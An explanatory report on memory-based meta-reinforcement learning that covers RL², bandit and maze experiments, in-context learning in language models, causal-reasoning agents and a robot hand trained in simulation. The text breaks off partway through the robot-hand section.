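# Meta-reinforcement learning agents and in-context learning

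## What are reinforcement learning, meta-learning and in-context learning?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an artificial agent to learn new tasks quickly. Researchers train the agent by trial and error on many related tasks. If the training works, the agent needs only a little experience to do well on a related task it was not trained on. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups did this with recurrent neural networks, which have a memory. After training, they froze the networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the networks still improved with practice on each new task. Large language models have since shown a similar ability, called in-context learning, to pick up a task from examples in their input while their weights stay frozen.

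### Agents, rewards and hidden information

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. This is harder than supervised learning, where the learner gets the correct answer for each example, because the agent sees only the reward for the action it took and not the rewards that other actions would have produced.

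The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the possible states of the environment, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A moving car's position is not enough to define its state, because its next position also depends on its speed. Position and speed together come much closer. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 after 15 steps is worth 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

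Often the agent cannot see the whole state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. It could see the same view of a door from many different places, and the best action may depend on which place it is in. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the whole state. In a POMDP, the current observation is generally not enough to act well, so the agent needs some memory of the past. Instead of the full history, it can keep a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that retains everything needed to act optimally. One such summary is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the agent's past actions and observations.

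The bandit is the simplest task in which an agent must learn while collecting reward. It is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each action, or "arm", gives reward at a rate the agent does not know, and the agent has to find the best arm without wasting too many pulls on the others.

A small calculation with two arms shows why this is a dilemma. Suppose a player knows that the left arm pays one coin with probability 0.55. The player knows nothing about the right arm and treats every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so a pull is worth 0.5 coins on average. With one pull remaining, the left arm is the better choice, but with two remaining, it is better to try the right arm first. Two pulls of the left arm earn 1.10 coins on average. A first pull of the right arm earns only 0.5 on average, but the player can use the result to choose the second pull. After a win, the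 right arm's expected rate rises to 2/3, so the player stays with it. After a loss, it falls to 1/3, so the player switches to the left arm. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108 coins.

The gain is tiny here, but it grows with the number of pulls remaining. This is the tradeoff between exploration (trying an arm to learn about it) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best now). A strategy that balances the two as well as possible, given the prior probabilities and the evidence so far, is Bayes-optimal. The calculation is easy to do by hand for two pulls, but Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* that it is intractable for all but a very limited set of bandits. They score their agents by regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. A player who pulls a 0.55 arm ten times while the other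 arm pays 0.75 has a regret of 2 coins.

### Weights and hidden state

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and its weights determine how strongly one unit affects another. A feedforward network treats each input afresh. A recurrent network also carries some of its activations from one step to the next. These activations are its hidden state, and they follow a rule of this form:

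*new hidden state = f(old hidden state, current input; weights)*

The network uses the same weights at every step, but its hidden state changes, so the same input can lead to different outputs depending on what came before. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) therefore treats the state passed between steps as the network's memory. Most of the early work used a recurrent design called long short-term memory (LSTM), in which learned gates control when information enters and leaves memory cells. This lets the network retain information for many steps.

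### Learning in two loops

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the toy example of an agent that must find a goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. A standard algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn a single goal position, but an agent already trained on many such goals can find a new one in a few attempts.

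Their definition of meta-learning starts from what a learning algorithm is. A reinforcement learning algorithm is a function that takes in data (past states, actions and rewards) and gives back a policy. Normally people write that function. In meta-RL, a second learning process finds it, or finds part of it. There are then two loops:

1. The outer loop draws a task from a task distribution, a family of tasks with a probability for each.
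2. The inner loop runs on that task for one lifetime, which covers all the agent's interaction with the task before its memory resets. (Some papers call this an "episode", others a "trial".) During the lifetime the agent adapts.
3. The outer loop adjusts the weights so that lifetimes like this one bring in more reward on average, and then draws another task.

The outer loop maximizes the expected reward over a lifetime, averaged over the task distribution. The designer has to decide whether to count reward from the agent's first attempts. Beck and colleagues note that the agent can explore freely and take more risks if this reward is not counted. Otherwise, any reward lost while exploring lowers the total from the first step.

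Their example of meta-learning is a robot cook that trains in many kitchens so that it can quickly find its way around a new one. This takes far more data than training in one kitchen, and the robot may do badly in a kitchen unlike any it trained in. Meta-learning makes sense despite these drawbacks when the agent will have to adapt often, or when slow learning on the spot would be dangerous.

Meta-RL can also be viewed as one large POMDP. An agent starting a new lifetime does not know which task it faces, so the task is part of the hidden state. The agent observes the current state and its previous action and reward. The probability of each possible task given the evidence so far is a sufficient statistic. Learning a new task then means working out which task it is, and an agent with a memory can in principle do this without any change to its weights.

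Researchers have built meta-learning in several ways, which differ in where the inner loop takes place.

- In memory-based meta-learning, the agent adapts to a new task through changes in its hidden state, while its weights stay fixed.
- In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, the outer loop finds starting weights from which one or a few steps of gradient descent (small changes to the weights that reduce the error) are enough to learn a new task.
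- In the work that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, the outer loop finds an update rule, itself a neural network, which can then train new agents in environments that played no part in its discovery.

Only memory-based meta-RL learns a new task with frozen weights. It is the subject of this report, so "meta-RL" below means the memory-based kind unless stated otherwise.

### Where learning with frozen weights came from

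The idea goes back at least to 1990, when Cotter and Conwell published "Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn". *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) explains that the weights of such a network hold a learning algorithm, while the signals circulating in its recurrent loops hold what that algorithm has learned so far. The paper concludes that any recurrent network is already a learner of this kind, and that one with random weights is a very inefficient learner that ordinary training can improve.

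Hochreiter and colleagues had worked out how to do so in the same year. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, the network receives a number *x* at each step, along with the correct *y* for the previous step, and must output the *y* that an unknown function assigns to *x*. The function changes from one training episode to the next but always belongs to the same family. The one-step delay is essential because a network that received the current answer could simply copy it. The previous answer is useful only to a network that stores something about the function and applies it to the next *x*. After enough training, the network improved on new functions even when the researchers held its weights constant.

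The simplest of several families of functions that Younger and colleagues tested contained the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR and XOR. After training, an LSTM took about ten steps to learn each function. This is close to the best possible, because a learner must see all four combinations of inputs to identify a Boolean function for certain, and random draws take about 8.3 steps on average to produce all four. But training presented a random function 100 times per pass through the data, so the network had almost certainly been trained on all sixteen and was recognizing a function more than learning a new one.

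The quadratic functions are a better test, because their coefficients vary continuously and a test function is almost always new. Here the network needed about 35 examples, although six suitable ones would determine the six coefficients exactly. The learned algorithm therefore worked but was far from ideal.

They also examined the networks' memory cells. On the Boolean task, the cells held a four-digit binary code for the sixteen functions. On another family, where three numbers define each function, the cells held three continuous values. This is modest evidence from very small networks, but it suggests that the hidden state described the current task in roughly the form that the task family required. Of the recurrent designs they tried, only the LSTM succeeded fully.

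Fifteen years later, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) tried the approach on images in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*. They doubted that an LSTM's hidden state could cope with tasks that bring in a lot of new information at once, so they added an external memory. This is a table where the network writes entries and later retrieves the ones most similar to the current input. The table's size does not depend on the number of weights.

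Their main test used Omniglot, a collection of over 1,600 kinds of handwritten character with only a few examples of each. An episode showed images of five characters in random order, and the network had to give each image one of five labels. As in the 2001 work, the network received each correct label one step late. The researchers also reshuffled the labels between episodes, so the weights could not store the answers and the network had to learn them again in each episode. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers stopped all weight changes and tested the network on characters it had never seen. They also tested other networks and human volunteers on the same task.

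| Correct answers (%) | 1st showing of a character | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 24.4 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Network with external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| Humans | 34.5 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

The feedforward network is a useful control because it has no memory, and it stays near the 20% that guessing would give. The LSTM improves within the episode and then stalls, while the network with external memory learns most of what it needs from a single showing. Even its score on the first showing beats chance, apparently because it could rule out labels it had already matched to other characters. The comparison with humans is weaker than it might seem, because the volunteers had to remember five arbitrary pairings without notes, which tests working memory as much as learning.

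In all these experiments, the network received the correct answer one step late. The 2016 agents instead received their last action and the resulting reward, which turned the method into reinforcement learning.

### In-context learning

In-context learning is improvement at a task from material in a model's input, with no change to the model's weights. The term became common after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Suppose a user types the following:

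*tar → rat, pot → top, gum →*

A capable language model continues with "mug". The rule, which is to reverse the letters, isn't in the input, so the model has to infer it from the two examples. If the user gives it a new prompt with pairs that follow a different rule, the same weights will produce a different kind of answer. When the input instead contains the model's own past actions and the rewards they earned, learning from them is called in-context reinforcement learning.

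The prompt is structured much like the input in the 2001 experiments, with a series of questions and answers followed by a question whose answer is missing. By the definition above, Hochreiter's network was already learning in context. The training was very different, though, because Hochreiter and Santoro trained their networks to learn tasks from a chosen family, whereas a language model first learns to predict ordinary text, which nobody has arranged into such tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, observe that large models increasingly reproduce behaviour that researchers once had to engineer with special training schemes. They add that it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning without precise definitions and measures.

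Two questions remain. How far did the meta-RL work of 2016 to 2020 anticipate in-context learning in language models? And if training can produce a learning algorithm inside a network that nobody wrote, was this evidence for the worry that training also produces systems that optimize for their own goals?

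## How can a network with fixed weights go on learning?

A learning rule can stay the same while the numbers it works on change. Imagine a player at a two-armed bandit who keeps a running estimate of each arm's payout rate. After each pull, the player updates the estimate for that arm:

*new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × reward*

An estimate that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a win, then falls to 0.495 after a loss. After many pulls it hovers around the arm's true rate, so a player who tries both arms and then favours the one with the higher estimate will usually end up on the better arm. The player learns only by updating the estimates, while the constants 0.9 and 0.1 stay fixed.

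A recurrent network can run this rule with frozen weights, because its weights can store the constants and its hidden state can store the estimates. An LSTM is well suited to this because it copies its memory cells from one step to the next by default (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018). If the gate on the old content is at 0.9 and the gate on new input is at 0.1, a cell computes the running average above, except that it also squashes the input. If the last pull was on the other arm, the gates can move to 1 and 0, leaving the estimate unchanged.

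The same trick works for much more complicated rules. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate most of the weight-changing learning algorithms then in use. Younger and colleagues illustrate this with a single connection. An ordinary algorithm computes the connection's new weight from its old weight, its input, its output and the error. A second network with fixed weights can compute the same function and send the result round a loop, so that the value once stored as a weight becomes a signal.

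The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not how to find them. In November 2016, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind showed how to find them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI presented nearly the same method that month in *RL²*. The title stands for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", where the outer loop is the slow learning and the inner loop is the fast learning.

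### The training procedure

Both groups trained their agents in essentially this way:

```
start with random weights θ
repeat until training ends:
    draw a task M from the task distribution
    reset the hidden state h
    for each step of the lifetime:
        feed in the observation, last action and last reward
            (RL² adds a flag that marks the end of an attempt)
        compute the new h from the old h and these inputs, using θ
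        choose an action, using h and θ
        collect the reward
    adjust θ to raise the total reward over a lifetime

to test: freeze θ, draw new tasks and run only the lifetime
```

The outer loop uses the reward to adjust the weights, as in any reinforcement learning, but the network also receives the reward as an input, along with the action that earned it. At the first step there is no previous action or reward, so Duan and colleagues fill those inputs with placeholder values.

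Beck and colleagues write the objective as an average within an average:

*J(θ) = E over tasks M ~ p(M) [ E over lifetimes in M [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ]*

The innermost part is the total discounted reward from one lifetime, where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is the discount factor. The inner average covers the different ways a lifetime in task *M* can turn out with weights *θ*, since both the agent's choices and the environment can be random. The outer average is over tasks drawn from the distribution *p(M)*.

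The sum has to cover the whole lifetime. If it stopped after the first attempt, the agent would gain nothing from exploring to improve later attempts. Duan and colleagues also point out that maximizing total reward is equivalent to minimizing regret, which is the difference between what the agent earns and what a player who knew each task from the start would earn. That player's earnings do not depend on *θ*, so each extra coin the agent earns reduces its regret by one coin.

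Wang and colleagues made the weight changes with an algorithm called advantage actor-critic. The network has two outputs, a probability for each action and a prediction of the reward still to come. The algorithm compares the reward that followed an action with the prediction:

*advantage = reward that followed − reward predicted*

The algorithm changes the weights to make that action more likely in that situation if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Another term rewards the network for keeping its choices random. In the bandit experiments, the researchers gradually reduced this term to zero during training, so that the agent tried many things early and chose less randomly later.

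An action depends on the hidden state, which depends on everything that came before. The algorithm therefore traces the effect of each weight backwards through the sequence of steps, a method called backpropagation through time. In the bandit experiments it could do so over the full lifetime. If the network stores the result of pull 3 and this leads to a better choice at pull 60, the weights that controlled the storing get part of the credit. Training can therefore improve the agent's memory even though it scores only rewards.

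A network needs a lot of training before it can learn with fixed weights. For the basic two-armed bandit, Wang and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, or two million pulls. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits, with only 100 pulls on each to find the better arm.

### Why the learning goes into the hidden state

In that task, the researchers drew each arm's payout rate at random between 0 and 1. The network starts each lifetime with the same weights and hidden state whichever bandit it faces, so a policy that ignores the history has to treat all bandits alike. Averaged over bandits, each arm pays 0.5 coins per pull, so that policy earns an average of 50 coins in 100 pulls, whichever arms it chooses. The better arm pays 2/3 of a coin on average, so a player who knew which arm was better would earn about 67. The network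 can get some of those extra 17 coins only by acting on the history.

The outer loop cannot raise average reward by storing the better arm in the weights, because each lifetime brings a new bandit in which either arm is equally likely to be better. If the left arm gives high rewards in one lifetime, the update may tilt the weights towards "left", but over thousands of lifetimes these tilts cancel out. A tilt towards "repeat the arm that just gave a reward" accumulates, because it helps on average whichever arm is better.

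This argument does not depend on which outer algorithm trains the network. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, trained a recurrent network on two-armed bandits with Q-learning, which teaches a network to predict the total reward that will follow each action. Their network also kept adapting to new bandits after they froze its weights.

However, Duan and colleagues write that the agent is "forced to integrate all the information it has received" only if different tasks require different strategies. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied tasks near the boundary of this condition. In their bandit, one arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's average reward is drawn for each lifetime from a bell curve centred on −1. The second arm is usually worse but sometimes better, so the agent has to decide whether trying it is worth the likely loss.

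Suppose a single pull reveals the second arm's average exactly. That pull yields 1 less, on average, than pulling the first arm. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, being able to switch to the second arm when it is better adds an average of about 0.083 to each remaining pull. Exploring then increases the expected total only if the lifetime has at least 14 pulls. If the standard deviation is 0.5, good second arms are so rare that the lifetime would need about 237 pulls. With noisy payouts, the lifetime must be longer still, because the agent needs several pulls to judge the arm.

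Lange and Sprekeler worked out the best strategy for a range of such conditions and trained networks on each. The networks largely matched the theory. Where exploring was the best strategy, they tried the uncertain arm and used the result. Elsewhere they always chose the safe arm, even in lifetimes where the other one was better. The researchers also trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, close to the boundary between these two kinds of condition. Exploring was still the better strategy there, but only some of the networks learned to do it, and others never tried the uncertain arm. So training a network with memory on varied tasks does not guarantee an agent that learns. It can produce a fixed habit instead, either because a habit is the best strategy or because training got stuck.

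### Removing the reward

To check that their agents used the rewards they received, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs and left the other inputs in place. Performance fell to chance on every two-armed bandit they tested, including the easiest, where one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, so that even a single pull would usually reveal the better arm. Performance also fell to chance in a task with two stages of choice.

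The researchers expected this result. A bandit player that never sees a payout has only a record of its own pulls, which contains no information about the arms. The control is still useful because it rules out a leak. If the agent had found some other clue to the better arm, or if the test bandits had favoured one arm, the score would have stayed above chance.

Freezing the weights rules out the possibility that the agent improves because the outer loop is still updating them. With frozen weights, the agent continues to improve within a lifetime, and the improvement depends on the rewards it receives as inputs, so what it has learned about the current task must be in its activations.

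The inner loop can also learn much faster than the outer one. In a 2018 simulation, Wang and colleagues set the outer learning rate to 0.00005, while the learning rates they inferred from the frozen network's choices were orders of magnitude larger. The comparison is loose because the outer rate scales changes to weights, while the inferred rates describe how far an estimate moves after each outcome.

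The frozen network can still be said to learn because it fits Beck and colleagues' definition of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its past actions and rewards go in, and the resulting hidden state, together with the weights, determines how it acts next. Beck and colleagues also accept that the trained network follows one fixed policy that takes the whole history as its input, and they treat the inner loop and the policy as a single object that depends on the history. The same view now applies to language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) gives a language-model agent several attempts at one task and keeps the full record in the model's input, which plays the role of the hidden state.

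### How the two papers differ

The two methods are so similar that later authors often refer to both as RL², although their papers use the terms "trial" and "episode" with the meanings swapped.

| | Wang and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, between two memory resets | "episode" | "trial" |
| One round within it, such as a pull of an arm | "trial" | "episode" |
| Recurrent network | LSTM | gated recurrent unit (GRU) |
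| Outer algorithm | advantage actor-critic | trust-region policy optimization |
| Inputs besides the observation | last action, last reward, and in most tasks the time step | last action, last reward, termination flag |

A GRU is closely related to the LSTM and also uses gates to protect its memory. Trust-region policy optimization makes training more stable by limiting how far the policy can move in a single update. Neither choice is essential to the idea. Wang and colleagues say that they did not set out to compare network designs.

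Duan and colleagues included the termination flag for tasks that the agent attempts repeatedly, such as the maze in one of their experiments. When the agent reaches the target, the environment returns it to the start but leaves the walls and target in place. An ordinary agent with memory might clear its hidden state before each attempt. RL² carries the hidden state over, so what the agent found on the first attempt can shorten the second. The flag marks the return to the start, which the agent might otherwise mistake for a consequence of its last move.

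Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state at each new attempt, but this brought no improvement. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes carrying the whole state across attempts as a widely used practice in meta-RL.

### Paying for information

In an ordinary bandit, an agent can do fairly well by pulling whichever arm looks best and learning from the results. Wang and colleagues designed a bandit where the best first move is to pull an arm that looks bad.

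The agent gets five pulls on a bandit with 11 arms. One of the first ten arms is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The target changes at random between lifetimes. Arm 11 gives one tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that the target is arm 2. The reward from arm 11 is never more than 1 and averages 0.55. An untested arm among the first ten gives 1.4 on average, since it has one chance in ten of being the target.

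An agent that first pulls the arm that reveals the target earns the 0.55, then 5 on each of the other four pulls. An agent that searches blindly tries a new arm each time until it hits the target, then keeps pulling that arm. By pull *k* it has found the target with probability *k*/10, so that pull earns 1 + 4 × *k*/10 on average.

| Pull | Ask first | Search blindly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
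| 2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Total | 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 | 11.0 |

Asking loses 0.85 on the first pull but is far ahead by the second. Trying one arm first and asking only if that fails earns about 17.4, which is less than asking at once. The outer loop in this experiment discounted later rewards quite steeply, with a factor of 0.8, but asking still earns more, about 12.4 compared with 6.8.

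The trained agent found the best strategy. With its weights frozen, it pulled arm 11 first and then pulled the target for the rest of the lifetime.

Two standard bandit algorithms did worse. Thompson sampling makes a random guess about the task, in proportion to how probable each possibility is, and pulls the arm that would be best if the guess were true. Arm 11 is not the best under any guess, so the algorithm never pulls it for information. Even with the correct probabilities supplied in advance, it searched by trial and error. Upper confidence bound (UCB) gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often. It tried every arm once before repeating any, so with only five pulls it could not go back to the target after finding it.

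This is good evidence that training on reward alone can produce an agent that gives up reward for information. It is weaker evidence of learning in the hidden state. Arm 11 was always the informative one and its code never changed, so the weights could store both facts. There were also only ten possible tasks, and the agent had almost certainly met them all in training. In principle, it could even manage without a memory. It could use the time step to know when to pull arm 11, use the last reward to choose the next arm, and repeat its last action after a payout of 5. Two-armed bandits with random payouts are a better test of memory, because one win or loss gives little information and the agent has to combine many of them.

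Later work also found that training often fails to discover this kind of strategy. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, built a bandit whose first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms pay 0 on average, but some pay much more. The agent has 100 pulls, so it should test the other arms and then stay with the best one. Four out of five RL² agents learned to pull only the first arm and earned 50, while Thompson sampling earned about 123 on the same bandits. When the researchers changed the first arm's payout to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up a guaranteed reward, RL² did well.

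Norman and Clune trace the failure to the start of training. A new agent cannot yet use what it finds, so exploring only reduces its reward. Choosing arms at random earns about 5 coins in 100 pulls, while the safe arm earns 50. The outer loop therefore trains the agent to stop exploring, and without exploring it cannot learn to use the results. Their method avoids this by training one policy only to explore and another only to use what the first has found, and combining the two after training.

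The 11-armed bandit contains the same trap, but a much shallower one. Asking does as well as picking among the first ten arms at random if the agent follows the hint on only about a quarter of its second pulls. The researchers also made the hint easy to read by giving each possible payout its own input, and the term that rewards random choices kept the agent trying arm 11 early in training. This probably explains why their agent learned to ask. The objective favours exploration in both bandits, but the outer loop can reinforce a strategy only if it already earns at least slightly more reward when the agent first tries it by chance.

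## How well did the agents of 2016 to 2020 learn new tasks?

On small bandit problems, the trained networks learned about as quickly as the best hand-designed algorithms. They fell behind as lifetimes grew longer, and they did badly on kinds of tasks they had not trained on.

### Bandits

Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both compared their agents with Thompson sampling, which acts on a random guess about the arms, with UCB, which favours arms it has tried less often, and with Gittins indices. In the version of UCB that Duan and colleagues used, an arm's score is

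*average payout + c × √(2 log t / n)*

where *t* counts all pulls so far, *n* counts pulls of this arm, and *c* is a constant that the researchers tune. The bonus shrinks as the player pulls the arm and slowly grows while the player neglects it.

A Gittins index is a break-even rate for trying an unknown arm. Suppose a player has two pulls left and can choose between an arm with a known payout rate and an unknown arm for which every payout rate is equally likely. The unknown arm is worth trying first if the known arm pays less than 5/9, or about 0.556. This break-even rate is higher than the unknown arm's average of 0.5 because the first pull also provides information for the second. The Gittins index is the same kind of rate for a game that continues forever with discounted rewards. In that game, if the arms are independent, always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal.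 In a game with a fixed number of pulls, it is only close to optimal.

Wang and colleagues used an LSTM with 48 hidden units. On two-armed bandits with independent payout rates, it had lower regret over 100 pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than Gittins indices. They trained agents with 100 random combinations of training settings, picked the five that did best on half of the test bandits, and reported the average of those five on the other half. The result is therefore for well-tuned agents, and a typical run would probably do worse.

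Duan and colleagues tried more arms and longer lifetimes. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits for some of their settings. "Greedy" always pulls the arm with the best record so far.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
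| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 pulls, the greedy strategy does as well as Gittins, so this setting hardly tests exploration. The settings with 100 pulls do test it, and RL² comes within one coin of Gittins or slightly beats it in them. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² falls clearly short, and its gain over random play is about 88% of Gittins's gain.

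That gap may exist because a network of this kind cannot carry out a strategy as good as Gittins, or because the outer loop fails to find the right weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues recorded the Gittins strategy's actions and trained the same network to imitate them. On test bandits, the imitator did as well as Gittins, so suitable weights exist and reinforcement learning had failed to find them. Imitation is easier because it supplies a correct action for every pull, whereas the outer loop has to determine which of 500 pulls earned the rewards.

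### When the arms are related

Hand-designed bandit algorithms usually treat the arms as independent. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on bandits whose two payout rates always add up to 1, so that a loss on the left arm is evidence in favour of the right one. They used four families of these bandits. The rates are 0.1 and 0.9 in the easy family, 0.25 and 0.75 in the medium family, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard family. In the uniform family, the left arm's rate can be anything from 0 to 1. They tested agents trained on each family, and agents trained on independent arms, on all five kinds of bandit.

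Agents trained on related arms did about as well as Gittins on related arms, and better than agents trained on independent ones. They did worse on independent arms. This could happen if, for example, the arms pay 0.7 and 0.9 and the agent starts with the 0.7 arm. It wins most of the time, which in its training meant that the other arm paid about 0.3. So it keeps pulling the 0.7 arm for the rest of the lifetime, and earns on average 0.2 fewer coins per pull than it would from the other arm.

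The agents also did well on some families they had not trained on. Those trained on the easy or medium family did well on the uniform one, and on the hard family they matched or slightly beat agents that had trained on it. Wang and colleagues count this as generalization beyond the training distribution, but all four families share the same best strategy. A player can add one point for a win on the left or a loss on the right, subtract one point for the opposite results, and pull the left arm whenever the total is positive. Both arms give the same information, so a player never needs to give up expected reward to explore. An agent that learned this rule on the easy family could use the same rule on the hard one.

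Agents trained on the hard family did relatively poorly on the other related families, though by the same reasoning they should have done well everywhere too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hard family was difficult to train on. The small reward at stake fits that explanation. Over 100 pulls, the better arm earns 10 coins more than random play in the hard family, compared with 40 more in the easy one.

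### Random worlds and mazes

Duan and colleagues tested agents on random decision problems in which, unlike in these bandits, an action can affect later rewards. Each problem has 10 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state has its own average reward and probabilities of leading to each state. An attempt lasts 10 steps and always begins in the same state.

They compared RL² with several algorithms designed for such problems. Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling by drawing a guess about the whole problem before each attempt and following the best policy for that guess. An optimistic variant favours guesses in which rewards are high. Another algorithm, BEB, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in a given state.

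| Attempts | Random | Posterior sampling | Optimistic variant | BEB | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 138.1 | 144.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 904.4 | 930.7 | 917.8 | 936.1 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1939.5 | 1973.9 | 1935.1 | 1913.7 |

RL² does better than the other algorithms at 10 attempts but falls behind at 100. Its early lead makes sense because 10 attempts provide only 100 steps of experience, and a complete description of one of these problems takes 500 numbers (50 average rewards and 450 transition probabilities). Duan and colleagues think that RL² learned to settle for a decent policy early, while the other algorithms were still exploring. They attribute its weaker results over many attempts to the outer loop, which has a harder problem to solve as the number of attempts grows.

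In the maze experiment, the agent saw only a first-person view. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at each step, so shorter routes earned more reward. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two attempts at each, and was tested on 1,000 others. It took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target on its first attempt and 39.1 on its second. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps on the first attempt to 151.8 on the second.

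The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Its second route was no longer than its first in 91.7% of small mazes but only 71.4% of large ones. When it got three more attempts at the small mazes, its routes took 42.6 to 43.9 steps, so it kept most of what it had learned but did not improve further. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

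Wang and colleagues describe a similar result from a navigation experiment by Mirowski and colleagues, in which the layout stayed the same and only the goal moved between lifetimes. An agent with memory took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A feedforward network did not get faster.

### Experiments on cause and effect

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested whether meta-RL could produce an agent that distinguishes correlation from causation. For example, if older people exercise less and also have weaker hearts, exercise and heart health will go together in the data even if exercise has no effect. Making people exercise is a better test, because it does not change their age.

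Each task has five variables, one of them hidden. A variable's value is the sum of its causes' values, some with a minus sign, plus a little noise. In the main version, the agent has four steps to experiment. At each step, it sets one visible variable to 5 and sees what happens to the other visible ones. In the quiz that follows, the environment sets one visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent then picks a visible variable and receives that variable's value as its reward.

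Suppose A raises B and lowers C. Setting A to 5 brings B to about 5 and C to about −5. If the quiz sets A to −5, the agent should pick C, which will be about 5. If the quiz sets B to −5 instead, A and C stay near 0, because B causes neither. An agent that relied on correlation would wrongly expect C to rise.

The agent was an LSTM with 192 hidden units. The researchers tested it with frozen weights on 408 causal structures that they had kept out of training, along with every relabelled copy of them. They varied what the agent could see and do:

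- One agent could only observe. It could ask to see a case in which a chosen variable happened to equal 5, but could not force that value. It still earned more than the best possible player who knows every correlation but ignores causes. Its advantage appeared only when the quiz variable had a cause of its own, which is where correlation misleads.
- An agent that could force values did clearly better than the observer when a hidden variable influenced both the quiz variable and another one. Over all cases its lead was marginal (p = 0.06).
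- A third version of the quiz asked what would have happened at the last experimental step if the environment had set a different variable, with the same random noise. An agent trained on this version did better than one without access to the noise, but only where the noise decided the answer.

The pattern of gains is more convincing evidence of causal reasoning than the average rewards, because the gains appear only where causal reasoning should help. A general gain in skill would have raised rewards everywhere.

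Dasgupta and colleagues also conclude that their agents learned to design good experiments, because they earned more than agents that chose variables at random. This is weaker evidence, because an agent could beat random choice by following the same routine in every lifetime, without adapting an experiment to an earlier result. With four visible variables and four steps, a good plan is to set each variable once, and four random choices do that only about 9% of the time (24 of 256 sequences).

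### A robot hand that adjusts to its cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used the RL² approach on a physical robot in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained an LSTM to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered hand, while ordinary solving software chose the moves. All training took place in simulation, where the physics differed from one lifetime to the next. For example, the size and mass of the cube varied, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8). Training started with a single simulated world, and the software widened these ranges as the network improved.

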